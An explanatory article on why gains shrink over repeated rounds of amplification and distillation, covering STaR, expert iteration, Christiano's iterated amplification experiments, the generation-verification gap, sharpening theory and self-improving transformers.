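# Diminishing returns over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation

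## What one round does and how its gain is measured

Amplification and distillation are used together to make machine-learning models more capable. Amplification improves a model's performance by using more computation on each question, for example by drawing extra samples, searching through possible moves, checking answers, or having several copies of the model work on parts of the problem. Distillation then trains the model to produce the amplified system's outputs directly. One amplification followed by one distillation is a round (many papers write "iteration" or "generation"). A round usually improves the model, so developers can amplify and train it again in the hope that the gains will add up.

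DeepMind used a loop of this kind in 2017 to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero, and researchers have since run similar loops on language models, mostly for mathematics and programming. The loops also matter to AI safety because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed one, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), as a way to train systems beyond human ability while a human still directs the training. It is less settled how the gain changes over repeated rounds. In many experiments the first round helps a lot and the third hardly at all, and in a few loops performance falls.

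### A round on a sum

Suppose a language model gets 47 + 38 right about one time in four. Its answers vary because language models pick their words partly at random. The developers sample 32 answers, of which about eight will be 85, and a program keeps only those that match an answer key. The developers do the same for thousands of other sums, then train the model on the answers they kept, including the working. Afterwards the model gets more sums right on the first try, without the 32 attempts or the key.

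In this example, the answer key is the verifier, which decides which samples to keep. Other loops use a proof checker, a majority vote among the samples, or the model's own judgement of its answers.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a similar loop to train a 6-billion-parameter language model to add two numbers of one to five digits. In each round, the model wrote out its working and one answer per problem, compared with 32 in the example above, and then trained on the working that ended in the right answer. The rounds continued until performance stopped rising. One version also showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and had it write working that led there. With those hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in the first round, and overall accuracy was 89.5% after 16 rounds.

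### Three loops

Here, filtered self-training means any loop that samples, filters and trains. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a larger one on Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They kept solutions whose final answer matched the key, up to ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. Like Zelikman's group, they trained from the original model in every round, and they used the improved model only to generate the next training set.

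Expert iteration replaces the filter with a search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their search simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. They trained a neural network to predict the search's choices, then used the network to guide the next search toward promising moves. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

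In IDA, the amplified system is a person helped by copies of the model. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human breaks a question into smaller ones, gives those to the copies and combines their replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. To add two long numbers, for example, the person might split the problem into shorter additions and handle the carry. The design has no answer key, and what counts as a good answer depends on how the human combines the pieces. The model has something to learn as long as the collaboration helps "at all". The paper's experiments were much simpler, using five toy algorithmic tasks and a hard-coded procedure in place of the human.

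The three loops therefore give very different kinds of evidence about later rounds. Filtered self-training picks among answers the model can already produce, while IDA is supposed to build answers that no single copy of the model would give.

### Scoring a model before and after

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

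Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose model A has a 25% chance of solving any sum on each try, while model B always solves a quarter of the sums and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but A's pass@32 is more than 99.9% and B's is still 25%. A filter can therefore improve A's accuracy a lot but can't improve B's, because B's samples for a given sum are either all correct or all wrong. Pass@k is also the highest accuracy a verifier can reach by picking one of k answers, since it can't pick a correct answer that was never sampled.

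A real verifier falls short of that. Its contribution is the generation-verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define as the improvement in a model's average score when its answers are reweighted or filtered by a verifier, before any training. Write J(f) for the average score of model f, and g for the verifier. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f).

If the earlier 32 answers, eight right and 24 wrong, are checked by an imperfect verifier instead of the answer key, and it passes three quarters of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, it keeps six of each. Half the surviving answers are right, up from a quarter, so the gap on this problem is 25 points.

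Training comes next, and it won't copy the filtered answers perfectly. If the trained model lands within some error ε of the filtered answers' score, then it scores at least J(f filtered by g) − ε. Subtract the old model's score from both sides and the result is the inequality of Song and colleagues, with t counting the rounds:

J(fₜ₊₁) − J(fₜ) ≥ gap(fₜ, g) − ε.

The gain from a round is at least the gap minus the distillation error. If the model in the example gets the sum right 45% of the time after training, the gain is 20 points, which is the 25-point gap minus the 5-point error.

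Three conditions have to hold for that floor to be worth anything.

Filtering helps only if the samples vary in quality. If a model always gives its most likely answer, the filter has nothing to choose between. Model B above also does no better with 32 tries than with one.

The verifier has to provide information about which answers are good. Even an answer key can fail at this, because it checks only the final answer and not the working. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more freely to get more correct answers and found that many had wrong working. On their arithmetic tasks, training on that working made the model stagnate. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, since a blind guess among five options passes one time in five. A model that verifies its own answers may also fail to recognise an answer it couldn't have given, which is how Song and colleagues explain the near-zero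 gap they measured on trivia questions.

Distillation has to be faithful. With an answer key the gap on the practice problems is very wide, and nearly everything then depends on how much of it carries over to problems outside the practice set. It isn't obvious how to measure this either. Anthony and colleagues trained two Hex networks on the same search, one on its chosen moves and one on how often it had explored each move. The networks mispredicted the search's move at almost the same rate, 47.0% and 47.7%, yet the second was clearly the stronger player. After more training data, that kind of network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so in this case the error was about zero. (That test came before any looping, and the search had no network to guide it.)

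Seven years earlier, Anthony and colleagues had similarly split a round's progress into the gap between the network and the search, and how closely the next network imitates the search. But they treated the search's strength as an upper bound on the next network, while the inequality of Song and colleagues gives a lower bound. I think the lower bound is the safer general claim, because a trained model can outperform the system it copied.

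A model can gain more in a round than the gap allows for simply by learning the answer format. Many benchmarks only count an answer if it appears in a fixed format, and an untrained model often puts the right number in the wrong place. Song and colleagues ran filtered self-training on grade-school word problems with the model as its own verifier, and their models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gained more in the first round than the gap allowed for. The excess came from learning the format, since the models scored higher under lenient marking than under strict marking before training, and the difference was gone after one round. A large first-round gain may include a good deal of this format learning, which can only happen once, so later rounds look worse by comparison. The remedy is to measure the gap separately from the change in score.

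Training on solved problems may also help the model with unsolved ones. In the version of STaR without hints, the model gave one answer per problem, so the filter could not improve its odds on any single sum. The model still improved in stages, learning longer sums once it was good at shorter ones, which suggests that its practice carried over. Song and colleagues allow for this possibility but saw only the format effect in their own runs.

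### Four curves

A plot of a model's score after each round usually resembles one of four shapes. The numbers here are invented pass@1 scores, in percent.

| Curve | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Shrinking gain | 40 | 48 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Plateau | 40 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rise then fall | 40 | 48 | 49 | 46 | 43 |

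Saturation is the state in which a further round adds little or nothing, as in the plateau row from round 3 on. Even a loop that works perfectly saturates. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the Go program's training as converging towards a fixed point, a network whose choices the search no longer changes. The network's strength at that point matters more than the fact that it has stopped improving.

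The same run can produce different curves on different measures. Using the same method on both, Singh and colleagues saw gains shrink on MATH, while performance on a set of programming problems rose and then fell. Song and colleagues found that, for one model on one benchmark, pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k.

### Shrinking gains and ceilings

Shrinking gains don't show where a loop's total gain will stop, or whether it will stop at all. If the rounds add 8 points, then 4, then 2, halving every time, the total approaches 16 and never passes it. The gains also shrink in a loop whose rounds add 8/1, 8/2, 8/3 points and so on, but their sum has no limit.

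| Total gain after | 1 round | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 11 rounds | 31 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1, … | 8 | 14 | 15 | just under 16 | just under 16 |
| 8/1, 8/2, 8/3, … | 8 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.2 |

After three rounds the two loops' totals are 14 and 14.7, a difference that few experiments could detect. Anthony and colleagues measured the difference in strength between their two Hex networks as 50 points, give or take 13. Even if every gain in the table were ten times larger, the two loops would be only about 7 points apart at round three, which is less than that margin of error. The ratio between successive gains distinguishes the loops better than the total does, because it stays at a half in the halving loop and climbs towards one in the other. But estimating it takes more rounds than many papers run.

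The second loop's total gain has no limit, but it grows more and more slowly. The loop needs 31 rounds to pass 32 points, 83 to pass 40 and 227 to pass 48. Each further 8 points takes nearly three times as many rounds as the last, so a developer paying for those rounds may not care much that the sum diverges.

The comparison also needs a scale with no top mark. Accuracy stops at 100%, so gains in accuracy have to shrink eventually, whatever the model is doing. Elo, the rating system from chess that Anthony and colleagues used for Hex, has no such maximum. A difference in Elo fixes the expected result between two players: a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%, a lead of 400 about 91%. (The game itself may still have a ceiling, since nobody can beat perfect play.)

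The choice of scale can change which of the four curves a run appears to follow. Suppose a model halves its errors every round, going from 80% accuracy to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Its accuracy rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, which looks like the halving loop, with gains shrinking toward zero. If each accuracy is converted to odds and put on the Elo scale, the gains are about 141, 130 and 125, which is close to steady. Song and colleagues address this by also reporting a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement. They give the example of a model that is already 99% accurate, whose absolute gap can't exceed one point however good the verifier is.

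## Why many rounds were expected to add up

IDA's designers did not expect its earliest rounds to be the most useful. When training starts, the model answers at random, so a person who consults copies of it gets no help, and the model can learn only the easy answers that the person produces alone. Those answers then help the person with slightly harder questions, the model learns the harder answers in turn, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues describe the amplified system as "modestly smarter" than the model alone at each point in training, with the model learning from a target that keeps changing.

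Small steps can add up to a lot because each one builds on the full result of the one before. Suppose the person always asks three subquestions. After the first round, the model imitates one person. After the second, it imitates a person with three assistants, each as good as a person, which makes a team of four. The team grows to 13 people after the third round and 29,524 after the tenth. A question in the tenth round still takes only one person and three calls to the model, because the model has already been trained to imitate the previous round's team.

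The collaboration can also be inefficient, as long as it helps a little. Christiano and colleagues argue that it would be enough for ten copies together to do 10% better than one. They note that human organisations often do far better than individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to split into parallel pieces, and nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics.

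### Amplifying a weak answerer

Christiano had made the case for a single step before the paper. In *Capability amplification* (2019), an essay first posted in October 2016 and later reposted on LessWrong, he asks how to turn a weak question-answering system A into a better one, A⁺, given plenty of time and as many calls to A as necessary. Suppose someone asks A whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A replies that it doesn't know. The person can still work out the answer by asking simpler questions that A can answer. A explains how to measure solubility and says that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

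He gives two reasons why this should be easier than building a capable and well-behaved system from scratch. The person already has an assistant only slightly weaker than the system they want, and they can work slowly. If A takes a second, A⁺ may take a day, which is 86,400 times as long.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the first reason in a comment under the essay. He argued that if people could efficiently improve any weak system, they could start from a neural network with random weights and repeat the improvement until they had solved the whole problem, so already having a weak system makes nothing easier. He made an exception for a starting point that is already strong, such as a person. He found the extra time and computation much more promising, because he expected a person who thinks for long enough to reach what now counts as superhuman performance.

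### Doubling a person's thinking time

Shah's account of IDA builds on that expectation. He leaves out the computation required and the training step, and assumes that amplification only gives a person twice as long to think. The process starts with the answers the person would give after one day. The first round produces the answers they would give after two days, the second after four, and round t after 2ᵗ days. Nine rounds cover more than a year of thinking, 14 more than 40 years, and 19 more than a thousand years.

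This shows how a system could overtake an expert who starts out ahead. Shah compares himself with the person who had asked him when an IDA system reaches human level. Given a day, Shah would do better than that person on questions about Berkeley's culture and worse on questions about Wikipedia's. With enough days, he could study Wikipedia and catch up. He suggests the other person's age as a rough upper limit on the time this would take, which for a 30-year-old comes to 14 rounds.

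IDA includes distillation because nobody can wait a thousand years for an answer or pay for the equivalent team. Shah hopes that distillation will make the system faster and change little else, though he expects the system to lose some ability in practice. He also had to explain why developers would use rounds at all, since a model that can match an expert by copying thousands of days of somebody else's thinking could presumably learn the same thing by copying the expert directly. Shah agreed that it could, given enough examples, but thought that this would be expensive. Developers can give a model better answers to copy, or they can have it copy the existing answers more closely, and he expected alternating between the two to be much more efficient than closer copying alone.

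Doubling the time spent on a problem does not necessarily double ability. Someone who has already spent 512 days on a problem may gain little from another 512. Shah's account also depends on a team of IDA copies, each thinking only briefly, doing the work of one person who thinks for a long time. For that to work, people must be able to rebuild the long reasoning behind expert performance out of small explicit steps. Researchers call this assumption the factored cognition hypothesis.

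### What has to hold in every round

Amplification requires copies of the model, coordinated by a person, to do better than a single copy. Christiano looked for obstructions, his term for dividing lines between weaker and stronger systems that amplification cannot cross. In one of his examples, people who each work for a single day and have never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. No one can learn the theory in a day, so the team has to understand it collectively and still write individual sentences that are correct. Christiano thought this sounded hard.

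In another, more artificial example, a person's brain holds a random function that turns any string of bits into a 0 or a 1, and the only way to find its value is to read the string to the person at one bit per second. If each copy of the person works for a day, a copy can process at most 86,400 bits. Splitting a longer string into parts doesn't help, because the function's value for a string is unrelated to its value for the parts. Further rounds add more copies, but each still has only a day. Christiano says the importance of such a limit depends on what the function contains. He would not care about random bits, but he would worry if they encoded how to make accurate predictions, because a system without that knowledge could lose out to one that had it.

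He expected the amplified answers to settle towards a fixed point over the rounds, as in the Go program. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the fixed point for IDA as a vast tree of people who consult each other. Training would need unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time to reach it exactly. Even at the fixed point, IDA solves hard problems only if people can always break down a task that they can't do themselves. Hubinger suggests this might fail for a task that takes a flash of insight, if a tree of people can't reproduce one.

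Distillation also has to lose less than amplification gained, so a collaboration that helps only a little needs very faithful training. As an example, assume that every round brings the paper's 10% improvement, which the paper does not claim. If the trained model matches the amplified system exactly, 25 rounds make it almost 11 times as good. If it falls 5% short each time, 25 rounds make it three times as good. If it falls 10% short, each round leaves it 1% worse than before, and after 25 rounds it has lost more than a fifth of its ability.

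The total also depends heavily on the assumption that every round gives the same percentage improvement. If the first round improved the model by 10% and each later round by half as much as the one before, the model would never become more than about 21% better than it was at the start. Many rounds can add up to a large improvement only if the gains don't shrink too fast, and the argument for IDA gives no rate at which they shrink.

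Choosing the training questions is a further problem. They have to include the questions users care about and every subquestion that comes up along the way, because the copies can be relied on only for the sort of question the model has practised. The mix also affects how the model divides its limited capacity among easy and hard questions. Christiano and colleagues leave the system's designer to construct a suitable set, which could be a lot of work if the useful subquestions change as the model improves.

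All these conditions must hold at the same time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to Christiano's approach in 2018 on roughly these grounds. He wrote that when he raised a difficulty, Christiano's reply would settle part of it but seem to make other difficulties worse. He considered the difficulties severe and could see no concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked.

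### The 2018 experiment

Christiano conceded in the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the Go program is "better-grounded" than IDA and more likely to be stable. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both players are terrible, so training always gets some signal about the real objective. IDA has no such score, and its model learns from answers that depend on its own answers, so it wasn't obvious that training would settle on anything sensible. Christiano said this uncertainty was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

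The five tasks were puzzles with known solutions, which the researchers withheld from the model. Each puzzle came with a block of data, such as a network of points and links, and a set of questions about it. The hand-written program that stood in for the person could look up basic facts in the data without error.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
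| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of a shuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
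| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first step of the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

A second network learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined the replies, so the program did not have to handle every question itself. This imitator produced the training answers by sending subquestions to the main model. All of this ran at the same time, so the experiment had no separate rounds, and the amplified system improved continuously while the model trained on its output. To keep the training target from changing abruptly, the researchers built the amplified system from a running average of the model over about 1,000 training batches, which early trials suggested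 made training more stable.

The researchers also made the puzzles larger during training. They started at size 8 (a shuffle of eight items, for instance) and raised the size, up to 64, whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Those answers came from the amplified system, so the 85% measures agreement with that system, not correctness. The gradual increase was not part of the IDA method. Christiano and colleagues say that ordinary supervised learning on correct answers also needs it to learn these tasks in a reasonable time.

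On all five tasks the model ended up about as good as one trained on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the amplified version needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program and no correct answers except for the basic facts. That would greatly reduce the work of a human expert who had to supply the examples. In these puzzles an algorithm could have supplied them easily, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations of how to split a question.

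The saving required roughly twice as much computation per question. Each training answer took between three and ten runs of the model and the imitator, and the model trained on that answer about ten times before the researchers discarded it. Producing an answer therefore took about as much computation as learning from it. The researchers produced the answers in parallel on a separate machine, so training took no longer.

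### Repeated halving

Permutation powering shows most clearly how the levels build on one another. Take a shuffle of eight numbers that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1. Where does 1 end up after nine repeats? The program needs the result of four repeats from 1, which is 7, then of four repeats from 7, which is 2. It then looks up where one more repeat sends 2, and the answer is 7. The two four-repeat questions go to the model. If σ stands for the shuffle and σᵏ for k repeats of it, the rules are

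σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

The model learns two and three repeats first, because the program can work those out by lookup alone. Once the model has learned them, the program can use its answers to work out four to seven repeats, and once the model has learned those, eight to 15. Two more levels, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63, complete the task. Without the training in between, a question about 45 repeats would break down into 45 lookups, which is no better than following the shuffle step by step. With it, the program asks the model about 22 repeats twice and does one lookup. Christiano and colleagues say that none of the five decompositions is efficient if a computer simply applies it recursively.

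To cover the subquestions in training, the researchers first picked one of the five levels at random and then a number k within it. Each level got a fifth of the questions, so every subquestion was also a reasonably common training question. If they had chosen k evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have come from the top level and only about 3% from the bottom one, on which all the others depend. They could balance the levels this way because they knew in advance exactly which subquestions the program would ask, whereas a designer working with real people would have to guess.

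### Accuracy at each depth

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on this task separately for each level, or depth, with one curve for the model and one for the amplified system. At the lowest depth, the amplified system soon reached 100% because it does not rely on the model there. The curves for greater depths rose later.

At any given depth the model scored below the amplified system, because it was learning to imitate it. The amplified system at the next depth then scored slightly below the model at the depth before. To see why, suppose the model answers 98% of the questions at some depth correctly. A question one level deeper needs two of those answers, and with independent errors both are right about 96% of the time. An error in the first answer almost always spoils the result, since a shuffle never sends two items to the same place, and a correct second answer about the wrong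 item leads somewhere wrong. If the model then learns the deeper level with 95% accuracy, the level after that starts from about 90%. (These percentages are invented. The real differences were small.)

The amplified system scores lower at the new depth than the model did at the old one, but it is still worth copying. The model starts with almost no ability at the new depth, far below the amplified system's 96%. A loop can therefore teach a model more while losing a little accuracy at each step, which raises the question of how much these losses add up to over many more steps.

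The curves also have a sawtooth shape because accuracy dropped suddenly each time the researchers made the puzzles larger. These drops reflect harder puzzles rather than a decline in the model's ability.

The climb in this task is therefore a real example of one level of ability making the next possible without an outside score to guide it. But the climb has only five levels, so the model's accuracy had to level off at the top whatever IDA might do with more room, and the experiment can't show how the gain from a sixtieth step would compare with that from a sixth. The rules for splitting questions were also exact, so two correct halves always gave a correct whole. That isn't true of subquestions like the cost of a transit system or its usefulness to the people who live near it. The paper says its experiments shed no light on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, and OpenAI's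 *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, explains that the team had not yet used a real person because doing so would introduce complications.

A natural next step was to replace the exact rules with learned ones. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed trying IDA on high-school mathematics to see whether a model that learns to split problems can beat ordinary supervised learning. A short overview of their proposals, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, says that IDA is meant for tasks that people know roughly how to approach and can do reliably in easy cases. High-school mathematics fits that description, and the experiment would also have shown whether the gains persist when the model sometimes splits problems incorrectly.

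## Two explanations of why the gains run out

In most loops that researchers have run on language models, the gains shrink within a few rounds, whereas IDA needs them to continue for many. Researchers explain this in two ways. The sharpening explanation is that a loop with no outside input can't teach a model anything new. It can only make the model give its better answers more often, so the gains stop once the model usually gives them. The faulty-loop explanation is that plateaus come from defects in particular loops, such as a verifier that accepts wrong answers, and that repairing the defect lets the model improve further.

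Both explanations fit a curve that rises and flattens, so the curve alone isn't enough to choose between them. But a developer who accepts the sharpening explanation would stop early or look for outside input, while one who accepts the faulty-loop explanation would inspect the loop and carry on.

### The information argument

The sharpening explanation rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing some data can't increase what the data reveal about their source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training loops. Write X for whatever makes answers right or wrong in a task, and Zₜ for the model after t rounds. Suppose the model writes its training set using only its own parameters and random numbers, and the next model learns from that set alone. Then

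I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ),

where I(X; Z) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. The best such a round can do is lose nothing. Since samples are limited and training is imperfect, it will usually lose something, so Li and colleagues expect the model to get worse. They call a loop of this kind information-closed.

A loop in which the model grades its own answers is closed in this sense, because the grades also come from the model. Song and colleagues gave the same reason, less formally, for not expecting their self-grading models to keep improving forever. Their models did improve at first, though, and the inequality doesn't explain how.

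### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the gains come from knowledge that a model can hold but rarely uses when it writes. A language model writes a response one token at a time, and a series of likely tokens doesn't always form the most likely response. Calculating the probability that the model gives to a finished response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known efficient method always works. Sampling many responses and keeping the most probable one is a way to search for it that takes a lot of computation. Training then stores the result in the model, which improves without any new information.

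They call a score that depends only on the original model a self-reward, and they define sharpening as any process that shifts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. The target for a question x is y\*(x), the original model's single most likely response, including its working. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. A δ below one half is enough in practice, because a model that picks the most likely token at each step will then reproduce y\*(x) exactly.

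The definition doesn't mention correctness. If the model's most likely response is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong more reliably.

A sampler also has to come across y\*(x) before it can keep it. Huang and colleagues measure how hard that is with a coverage coefficient,

C = the average over questions of 1 / π(y\*(x) | x),

where π(y\*(x) | x) is the probability that the original model gives its favourite response. If the favourite turns up in one sample out of ten on every question, C is 10. If it turns up half the time on half the questions and once in a hundred samples on the rest, C is 51, so the questions with rare favourites dominate.

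Their main results are a floor and a method that nearly reaches it. In the worst case, any procedure that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a total number of samples m of at least about

C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))),

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between. Leaving the logarithms aside, favourites that are ten times rarer cost ten times as many samples, and halving the share of questions left unsharpened costs four times as many. Filtered self-training, with the original model's probabilities as the verifier, comes close to this floor. It needs roughly C/ε samples per question. (The proof assumes that the trained model is able to represent the filtered answers.)

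The theorems cover a single round, but a simple example shows what happens when rounds repeat. Suppose the model's most probable response has a 10% chance on each try, the filter keeps the most probable of ten samples, and training copies the result perfectly. That response is among the ten samples 65% of the time, so the first round raises its probability from 10% to 65%. The second raises it above 99.9%, so a third can add almost nothing. The filter never changes which response is most probable, so every round moves towards the response that was most probable under the original model.

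Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that preferring a model's more probable responses often helps. They sampled up to 50 responses per question from seven models and kept the most probable one. It was always better than a single random sample, but for some models it was no better than always picking the most likely next token. The gains mostly levelled off after 10 or 20 samples. In some cases more samples made the results worse, either because a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to quality or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning steps.

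They then trained two models on the kept responses. The small model Phi3.5-Mini improved its accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to its earlier score, but by only 2% on grade-school word problems. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best point in each training run. The 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, so a better verifier could probably have produced larger gains with the same models.

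Huang and colleagues also analyse reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses. For some kinds of model, this needs far fewer samples, and the number no longer depends on C. But the target is still y\*(x), so exploration only reduces the number of samples needed to reach the same ceiling. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) proposes exploration as a way past sharpening in tasks with checkable rewards. Those tasks are different because an outside check can reward a response to which the original model gave a low probability.

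### Copying and filtering

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider what happens without a filter. If a model R learns to predict samples from a model Q, its expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term is the unpredictability of Q's own output, which doesn't depend on R. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are identical. The student therefore does best by copying Q exactly, and the authors conclude that exact self-imitation "has no improvement direction".

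Imperfect copying is no better on average than perfect copying. In a simplified model where each generation redraws its output from N samples of the last, variety falls by 1/N of its current value each round. With 100 samples a round, half the variety is gone after 69 rounds. The model contains no neural network, but it isolates the loss caused by resampling.

Filtered self-training differs from exact imitation because the filter gives it a direction. Zenil and colleagues accept this and say that any objective that pushes the next model somewhere useful has become part of the learning system, so one has to ask what its judgements are based on. If the same model proposes and scores the answers, a rising score may only mean that its answers fit its own scoring better.

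Even a fixed judge from outside doesn't remove the ceiling entirely. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop of filtered self-training in which people act as the verifier. Someone sees K samples, say four pictures, and tends to choose the one with the highest reward r, and the next model trains on the choices. The average of eʳ rises in each round by at least

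((K − 1)/K) · Var(eʳ) / e^(r\*),

where r\* is the highest reward the first model can reach. So the guaranteed gain is proportional to how much the samples differ in quality. As the good samples take over, the differences shrink and the gains go with them. The loop converges to the best outputs that the first model could already produce, in their original proportions. The proof assumes a model of unlimited capacity that copies the chosen samples exactly, which leaves out the possibility that practice on one problem helps with another.

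### What counts as new information

Li and colleagues count a signal as external if it affects which outputs the loop keeps and the current model doesn't determine it alone. Proof checkers, program tests and fixed marking criteria qualify. With such a signal S, the limit on a round becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ),

where the last term is what the signal reveals about the task that the model doesn't already contain. An answer key starts out with a lot to reveal. Once the model can predict everything the key would say about the practice problems, the term is zero and the loop is closed again, although the key is still there.

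The signal also has to stay fixed while the model changes. Li and colleagues describe a judge model from their own unfinished work that guessed the marking criteria from a conversation and then trained on its own past verdicts. The responses it judged never changed, but it accepted fewer in every round and eventually rejected nearly everything. Freezing the judge would have prevented the drift. But if the frozen judge is a copy of the first model, everything in the loop still derives from that model, so no later round can contain more information about the task than the first model did.

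That limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because a model may contain the information needed for an answer without being able to give the answer. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of zeros that has a single 1 somewhere in it. The complete list fixes the position of the 1. Someone who has read only half of a list of 1,024 entries has on average 5.5 of the 10 bits needed to locate it, and gets the rest by reading on. Nobody adds anything to the list in the meantime. The rules of Go likewise determine the best move in any position, but it took AlphaGo Zero an enormous amount of search to play well. (Zenil and colleagues don't count Go as a closed loop, because its rules supply an outside score.)

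Computation alone can therefore give a model answers it could not produce before when those answers follow from what it already knows, but it can't supply a trivia fact the model never learned. The sharpening explanation is strongest for loops that only choose among whole answers. IDA combines partial answers, and the inequality doesn't rule out improvement over many rounds.

Huang and colleagues cite work showing that training cannot in general compress long step-by-step reasoning into a direct answer. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because its samples are independent and could all be generated at once. But when a team of IDA copies works through a problem in sequence, its reasoning is hard to compress, unless the trained model is also allowed to write out its steps.

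### Plateaus as faults

The best evidence for the faulty-loop explanation is a loop that kept improving. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model on two million correct sums with numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the units first. In each round, the model answered 50,000 new sums that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers, with no verifier to check them. After 84 rounds, it added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. A similar loop extended string copying from 10 digits to more than 120 in about 100 rounds.

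Lee and colleagues describe the progress as "without apparent saturation" and call self-improvement a "general purpose and scalable solution" for moving from easy problems to hard ones. When their loop failed on multiplication and on finding routes through mazes, they attributed the failure to the loop itself. The model's wrong answers entered the training set and produced more wrong answers, which they call an error avalanche. Filtering answers by length and by majority vote was enough to keep the loop going, even though both methods use only the model's own output.

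This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a loop only brings out answers the model could already give. It's consistent with the information argument, because sums of up to 16 digits contain everything there is to know about carrying. Over the rounds, the model went from applying a rule reliably at one length to applying it at every length tested. Still, the researchers helped the loop by choosing the problems. They knew that one extra digit makes a sum only slightly harder, and few subjects have such a convenient scale of difficulty.

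Each round of the loop also trained on the original correct sums and the data from all earlier rounds, with half the weight on the newest answers. Loops that throw old data away tend to do worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which accumulating data across rounds, or mixing in real examples, kept errors bounded. The share of real data may even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough. In a simple model by Zenil and colleagues, each new generation is a mixture of the last one and a fixed outside source. If the source's share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the initial error disappears in the long run. If it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains.

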